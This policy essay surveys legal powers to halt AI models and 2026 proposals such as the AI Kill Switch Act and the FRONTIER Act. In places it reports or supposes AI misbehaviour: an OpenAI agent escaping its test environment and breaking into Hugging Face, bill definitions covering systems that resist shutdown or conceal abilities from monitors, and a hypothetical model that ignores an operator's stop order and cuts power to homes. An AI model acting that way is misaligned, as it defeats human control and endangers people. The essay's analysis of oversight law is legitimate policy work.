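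The Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch for AI. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can use section 606(c) to close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. LawAI thinks the definition of these devices could arguably cover most of the computers in a data centre. But a device must be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, and racks of AI chips aren't built for that. Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject such a stretched reading.

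### Powers that depend on a foreign connection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president much clearer authority to impose bans. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. An executive order can then ban transactions involving a foreign country or foreign national, effective the same day. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades.

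The president could use the act to stop a Chinese company from selling AI subscriptions in the United States, or an American company from selling them abroad. But the president could not use it to stop a nurse in Ohio from using a model made and hosted in California, because no foreigner has any interest in the transaction.

The act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and LawAI finds it unclear whether the exemption covers a model's weights. If it does, courts could block an order against a model, as they did with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. President Trump issued an order against TikTok under the act in August 2020. Within months, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the resulting restrictions before they took effect, largely because the app carried the kind of material that the act protects. Congress passed a separate statute against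 TikTok in April 2024, more than three and a half years after the order, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following January.

A chatbot's maker could raise the same defence for the chatbot's answers, as Legion LegalTech did in its suit over Fable. The government might reply that a model is a tool, and that people made TikTok's videos. That reply is stronger when the order concerns the transfer of weights than when it stops people from reading answers.

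The Commerce Department's technology supply-chain rules rest on the same 1977 act and a 2019 executive order. They let the commerce secretary ban dealings in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. The secretary must first find that the dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk, for example of sabotage. The company normally has 30 days to answer a preliminary decision, and the department aims to finish within 180 days of opening a review. A ban can last indefinitely.

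The department first banned a company's products this way in June 2024, when it acted against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. New sales had to stop in July and software updates at the end of September, but existing users could lawfully keep using the software. A ban on DeepSeek would probably leave similar gaps. It could close the company's website and app to Americans, but copies of its models that people had already downloaded would keep working, and for longer than antivirus software does without updates. The rules do not cover models from American companies.

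### Injunctions from the Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, does not need a foreign connection to act. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC could in principle act before an AI model had hurt anyone.

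To stop the practice immediately, the FTC has to ask a federal judge, who weighs the public interest and the FTC's chance of winning. The judge can issue a temporary order within days. If the FTC plans to decide the case in its own proceedings, it must file its complaint within 20 days or the order ends. Otherwise the order can last until the case ends, and a final injunction can be permanent. This process is slower than Lutnick's letter, but a judge would see the evidence before the model went offline, so the halt would be less likely to collapse a month later.

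The FTC has stopped some uses of AI through settlements. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. LawAI notes that other settlements required companies to delete models built from illegally collected data. These cases concerned fairly ordinary consumer harms. A model that helps someone design a weapon may injure people who have never used the model. LawAI cites commentators who call the FTC's power an "awkward tool" for such dangers. The FTC has also become less willing to restrict AI. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

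State attorneys general can seek similar injunctions under state consumer laws. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January 2026 over Grok's sexualised images, although such a letter only threatens a lawsuit. California stopped Cruise by suspending its permits, but states require such permits only for particular uses, such as driving, and a general chatbot doesn't need one.

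California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to the developers of the most advanced models. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not let anyone order a model offline, so the state would need to use another law to do that. The act may also face a federal challenge, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

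### Free speech and the need for clear authority

Any American halt could also raise a First Amendment question, because courts are very suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that stops someone from publishing. In the 1990s federal courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the government has a better argument for restricting model weights than it had for encryption software, because weights control what a computer does and no human can read them.

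Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They think it probably protects text that people produce with a model. They argue that courts could still uphold a requirement for official approval before a company releases a model or gives people access to it, if the process had enough safeguards. A sudden halt would probably have few such safeguards.

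Mark and Scher see a second obstacle in the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. An agency that used a 1934 law about radio equipment to close a service with hundreds of millions of users would invite a challenge on this ground. It would have a better chance in court if it briefly stopped one model over a specific danger, because it would be claiming less power.

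### The supply-chain label on Anthropic

The government can also refuse to buy a model, and this power is much stronger. It used this power against Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for most military work, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Amodei refused.

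On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally declared it a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

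Hegseth based the declaration on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge their use in different courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the company challenged the use of section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a military purchasing law, in a district court in California. Only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear its challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

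Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had shown no urgency that could excuse skipping a hearing. The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's lawyers had also dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the model was running on military systems.

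Lin thought the officials' behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude, which would have implied that the country needed it. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who had written the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected the claims about free speech and due process.

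The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 act defines the risk as the possibility that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a company could meet this definition by openly enforcing its contract, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress was concerned with deceptive and hostile acts. Her reading seems more natural, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. The majority could answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item.

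The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's order prevents the government from enforcing the section 3252 label, the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic and the president's instruction to other agencies. Under the 2018 act, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. But the courts disagree about how closely judges should examine national security claims. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

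An exclusion can take effect at once and stay in force during a long court case. The 2018 act normally gives a company 30 days to respond, but an agency can postpone this step for urgent national security reasons. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have judges managing military technology during a war. The ruling came 206 days after Hegseth's declaration.

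The public could use Claude throughout the dispute. Anthropic released Fable 5 during the litigation, and Lutnick needed a different law to stop it. An exclusion can still put heavy pressure on a company. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the challenged actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Most of that pressure would have come from the wider ban on contractors, for which Lin found no legal authority.

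### The DeepSeek ban in civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security has used the 2018 act against DeepSeek. Its order directs civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove the ones they have. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, including American programs that run on DeepSeek's weights. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the order also applies to federal contractors and subcontractors.

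Homeland Security's main concern was that government workers might send sensitive information to servers in China, where the authorities have broad access to private companies' systems. It also worried about malware and security flaws. The first concern does not apply to copies that agencies run on their own computers, so only the danger of hidden flaws in the model or its software can justify banning those copies.

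The Department of Homeland Security's order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek was not an emergency response. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's original release date as 24 July 2026, about 18 months after DeepSeek launched its app. The *Federal Register* published the order on 20 October, 88 days later. The department acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that reviews suppliers. Agencies can ask for exceptions.

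These orders can last indefinitely. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes an earlier order that keeps the software company Acronis out of intelligence contracts and has no end date.

The ban does not affect people outside government work. Under the rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, private organisations must remove a banned product only in their role as federal contractors or subcontractors. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the ban does not cover personal use or private computers. A bank in Chicago with no federal contracts can therefore keep using DeepSeek, and so can a Treasury official on her own laptop, as long as she isn't doing government work.

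### Withdrawals under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems partly as products and lets officials take them off the market. It distinguishes a system, such as a program that screens job applicants, from a general-purpose model, such as the one inside ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on their own models.

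Under Article 79, a national authority with sufficient reason to suspect that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaks the act, it must give the company no more than 15 working days to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and must notify the Commission and the other member states.

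The authority must normally also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before taking a measure. Together, these steps could take five weeks on top of the evaluation. The authority can skip the response period if health or safety makes the matter urgent, and general EU product law requires it to act against products that pose a serious risk. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the national ban stands. If either objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months of the notification.

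The need to find a breach seriously limits authorities at present. The act's detailed safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. But the amending law that banned sexualised deepfake apps in December 2026 also postponed most of these duties to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an authority may find that a hiring program is dangerous without finding that it breaks a rule already in force. Article 82 partly closes this gap by letting authorities act against a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with the act, but it does not cover other systems. Authorities can act more easily against the few practices that the act prohibits outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm.

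Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in Western law to a power to halt a general-purpose model. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also ask for safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Under the act, a model is presumed to be in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and the Commission can demand access to the model to test it.

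The word "request" in Article 93 is misleading, because a company that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Prime Minister Kan's request to the owner of Hamaoka carried no such penalty.

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, as has the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to withdraw a model by early December, and no national authority seems to have announced a withdrawal under Article 79, so it is hard to know how quickly either would work. Article 93 sets no timetable, and the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could produce binding commitments but would take time. The article also sets no maximum length for a withdrawal, so one could last until the company fixed the problem.

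A developer could challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court and ask the judges to suspend it in the meantime. It would probably argue that the Commission had asked for more than necessary. But the Commission would be using a law written for AI models, so it would not have to prove that a chatbot is an export or a radio device. National regulators can still use the GDPR against dangers to personal data, as Italy did.

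The act mostly does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also suggests that the rules do not apply to a developer's purely internal use of its own model, provided that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company in California could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months without giving the Commission grounds to order a withdrawal.

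### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute can test models but cannot order anyone to withdraw them. The privacy regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, with as little as 24 hours' notice in an urgent case, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. Ofcom can ask a court to block an online service, but neither this power nor the privacy regulator's is suited to halting a model that helps someone attack a power station.

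In such a case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Such threats include disruption to electronic communications and to supplies of energy and money. Ministers must believe that the regulations are urgently needed and that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The regulations could probably order a data centre in Britain to stop running a model, including one its owner used privately. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this part of the act, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A court could strike down regulations that went further than the emergency required.

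China has more direct control. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one, and can have non-compliant foreign services blocked. They do not have to prove physical danger, since forbidden political content is also a violation. The rules set no general limit on how long a suspension lasts, and a company is unlikely to stop the central government in court. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

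China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, now includes AI safety among the risks the government must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Such a plan assigns responsibilities but does not create a new power to shut down a model. That power would have to come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Cutting a city's network would be a crude way to stop a model, but it would not require the developer's cooperation.

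### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had used AI to find weaknesses and had told the government about them. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

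The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The two companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures address part of the NSA's apparent concern, but the research can continue.

On the reported facts, the request has no legal force. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's secret communications, and it has no general power to license or stop private research. The request would be an order only if a statute, a contract or a formal direction from another agency bound the companies to comply. For example, the Commerce Department controls exports of some code-breaking tools and could send the companies "is informed" letters, which might prevent them from sharing unpublished work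 with foreign colleagues. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret, but only once someone has applied for a patent. A company that works on classified projects may have agreed to restrictions in its contracts.

A formal ban on the research would be hard to defend. Mark and Scher argue that an order to keep AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint, which courts allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A method for breaking the encryption that banks use might qualify. The companies' statement that the public faces no immediate threat would weaken that argument, although the danger could increase if they published the method.

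The NSA has relied on voluntary cooperation before. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, then withdrew the order after protests. A committee of academics and NSA representatives later recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency for review before publication, and some did. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger reasons to cooperate than those researchers had, since they want government contracts and Lutnick showed in June how quickly an official can take a model offline.

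### What each power can reach

Officials can stop a hosted model most easily, as Lutnick did in June. If people have already downloaded an open-weight model, officials have to find each copy or settle for stopping the businesses that openly offer it. A model used only within the company that made it is physically easy to switch off, but most of these laws apply only once a company sells, exports or publicly offers something.

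| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model already downloaded | Model used only inside its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by giving other work priority on the maker's computers | No practical reach | Perhaps, in the same way |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Dealings with foreigners, subject to the exemption for information | Foreign dealings, but not existing copies | Only if a foreign country or national is involved |
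| "Is informed" letter | Worked in June 2026, but no court has tested it | No, because published software is generally exempt | Access by foreign staff |
| Commerce supply-chain rules | Models from foreign adversaries | Sales and updates, but not existing copies | No |
| FTC or state injunction | Yes, if a judge finds a likely violation | Businesses that offer it to consumers | Unlikely |
| Exclusion from federal purchasing | Use by agencies and their contractors only | Copies used by agencies and their contractors | No |
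| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Systems offered or used in the EU | Identifiable businesses that supply or use it in a system | Some use within the EU, but not research or testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, within the EU | Further distribution by the maker, but not existing copies | Generally no |
| British emergency regulations | Yes, within Britain | Yes in law, but hard to enforce | Yes, if it runs in Britain |
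| Chinese rules on generative AI | Yes, if offered to the public in China | Businesses that offer it to the public in China | No |
| NSA request on cryptography | Research only, if the companies agree | No | Research only, if the companies agree |

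## The 2026 attempts to write a power to halt AI into US law

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's models offline. By early December, Congress had several bills and drafts to choose from but had not given any official a power designed to halt an AI model. President Trump preferred voluntary arrangements and signed one before the June halt and another after it. The bills differ most on whether an official must convince a judge before stopping a model or may stop it first and defend the decision later.

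### Testing before release

On 2 June, ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs several agencies to design a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

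An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The White House withdrew it on 21 May after Trump worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The order does not require developers to take part, and it gives officials no new way to delay a release if a test goes badly. Its testing section expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the order does not change agencies' other legal powers, so Lutnick could still impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not address what happens to companies that decline, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Lutnick's letter was probably a stronger incentive than anything in the order.

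The White House discussed the resulting framework with AI companies in August but did not publish it, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relays reports that companies must keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. That would restrict a model's use within the company that made it, which most existing powers cannot do, but only if the company agrees. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a participating company has promised. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

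### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

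The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

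A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The accord also does not let the White House take a model offline if an auditor finds a serious danger. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. Even without legal force, the accord could give officials better evidence than they had in June, if the companies let auditors share their findings.

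### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share open-weight models. The agent combined a version of OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities when they escaped the test environment. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, called the incident unprecedented and promised stronger protections around training and testing.

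No authority appears to have ordered a halt after OpenAI's models broke into another company, even though in June the government had stopped Anthropic's models over a jailbreak that nobody was known to have used in an attack. One explanation is that existing law gave authorities little to use against a company's internal testing. The June executive order told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to hack, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires an intentional intrusion, which would be hard to prove against a company whose test went wrong.

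### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). News coverage linked the bill to the break-in, but the drafting stamp on its text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

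- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the homeland security secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, the secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within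 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The order would have no expiry date, and the secretary would not have to state what would end it. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in June. The secretary could issue the order only after an incident. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable probably would not have counted as one, because researchers found it during testing and it had caused no known harm.

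The bill also fits the Hugging Face case poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, while this one began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", which the agent had left. That argument might justify an order against the released GPT model, but not against the unreleased one, which had no customers and no revenue.

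### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a more detailed power to halt AI that does cover models in internal use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a broader draft they published eight days before the June halt. They followed that draft in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

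The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the model must have taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model must also pose a present or impending risk of materially contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

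The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would lapse after at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding of facts. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

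Every order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, which Lutnick's June letter did not.

A company could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order. The secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But no court could review a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. This is a serious flaw because the June halt lasted 19 days, and a halt that long under this bill could end before a court had the power to examine the evidence.

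The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised halts, but an official could probably get around the restriction by citing a different danger. Lutnick, for example, had cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models.

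An order would also cover later models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but apparently not an unconnected person who had already downloaded an open-weight copy.

### The other proposals

Three senators were negotiating their own bill in September: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run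 the safety tests. Cruz also stopped a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft of its own. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would need to show an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its maker's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a threat to the department.

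Anthropic has an obvious interest in making halts harder to order. But its thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, so the more important difference is the judge.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban instead of a halting power. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that their September bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. It would also ban systems with certain precursor traits and pause the development of advanced AI. Officials would have to show that a model met the bill's definition, but not that it was about to cause a disaster, and companies would dispute whether their models met the definition.

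The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the method that Lutnick used. It would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet, which would weaken the main legal objection to the June order. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would not have to prove an imminent disaster or set an end date. Companies would have limited ability to challenge its decisions in court, because the 2018 export-control act exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review. The bill covers only foreign users, but the June order was also about foreign users and still led to everyone losing access.

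| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary | The secretary's determination | None | Reconsideration, then the appeals court in Washington | In House committee, 30 November |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Agency hearing, with a court only after a final order | In House committee in September |
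| Senate draft | Government judges a model unsafe | Not settled | Not settled | None reported | Federal court | No published text by 14 September |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat above the harm thresholds | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Proof to the judge | None reported | None reported | Circulating in October, not introduced |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The system falls within the ban | Congress, with a new department to enforce the ban | That the system meets the definition | Permanent ban | None reported | Introduced in September |
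| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use of controlled technology | Commerce Department | A national security or foreign policy judgement | None | Limited by export law | Passed the House only |

### Why none had passed

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes opposition from Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump. Johnson argued that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The June halt gave some support to his claim about the government's power.

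Supporters of regulation also disagreed about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than federal law does. Lieu said he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further.

In November's elections, Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Trump had said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended. Any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

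### An official's order or a judge's

Supporters of a quick order can argue that shutting down a safe model does less harm than acting too late against a dangerous one. Users of the safe model lose some hours or days of service, which the official can restore. If a model helps someone release a pathogen while a judge hesitates, nobody can reverse the result. The company also holds most of the technical evidence and might not have examined it yet, so a government that must prove its case first could fail only because it asked too early. The FAA grounded the DC-10 when it had only "reason to believe" that the design might not meet its standards.

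People who want a judge involved before a halt worry about how officials could use a power they alone control. Officials can pressure a company with the power even if they never use it, and a federal judge found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Review after a halt may also come too late, as in the lawsuits over the June order and the DC-10 ban. Courts can act quickly, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate harm.

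Suppose several electricity companies use the same hosted model to manage their networks. At midnight on a Saturday, the model ignores an operator's instruction to stop and cuts power to 40,000 homes. The operator disconnects it by hand. The model's maker suspends that company's access but keeps serving its other customers, including 300 hospitals. At 5 am, another of the electricity companies reports a power cut.

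| Hours after midnight | Official first, under the Kill Switch Act | Judge first, under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Homeland Security hears of the first power cut | Commerce hears of the first power cut |
| 6 | The secretary consults the other officials | Lawyers start collecting statements and records |
| 8 | The secretary orders a shutdown | Engineers are still comparing the two cases |
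| 9 | The model is offline everywhere | The model is still running |
| 12 | The maker asks for reconsideration | Commerce files its request |
| 14 | The shutdown continues | The judge hears both sides by telephone and asks for the second company's records |
| 20 | Records from the second company arrive | The same records arrive |
| 22 | The secretary can lift the order or wait | The judge rules |

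If the records show that the model caused both power cuts, the official will have stopped it at least 13 hours sooner than the judge would have, perhaps before it reached a third network. If a fallen tree caused the second power cut, the judge will probably refuse the request, but the official will already have cut off 300 hospitals from the model for 11 hours. The secretary could restore the model at once, but the Kill Switch Act would allow five days just to answer the maker's request.

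Some of this difference comes from the thresholds rather than from who decides. Under the Kill Switch Act, a single ignored instruction in critical infrastructure can count as a loss of control. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge might refuse even if the model had caused both power cuts, because the government would still have to show that more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in damage, were imminent. Congress could pair a judge with a lower threshold, or an official with a higher one, as the FRONTIER Act does.

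One possible compromise comes from surveillance law. In an emergency, the US attorney general can authorise foreign-intelligence wiretaps immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI could let the secretary stop the model at 8 am on Saturday but require an application to a judge by Tuesday. The order would lapse if the secretary missed the deadline or the judge refused. The hospitals would still lose the model on Saturday morning, even if the secretary was wrong. But the government would have to defend the order within days, whereas the Kill Switch Act leaves it to the company to sue and the FRONTIER Act could keep most cases out of court for 45 days.
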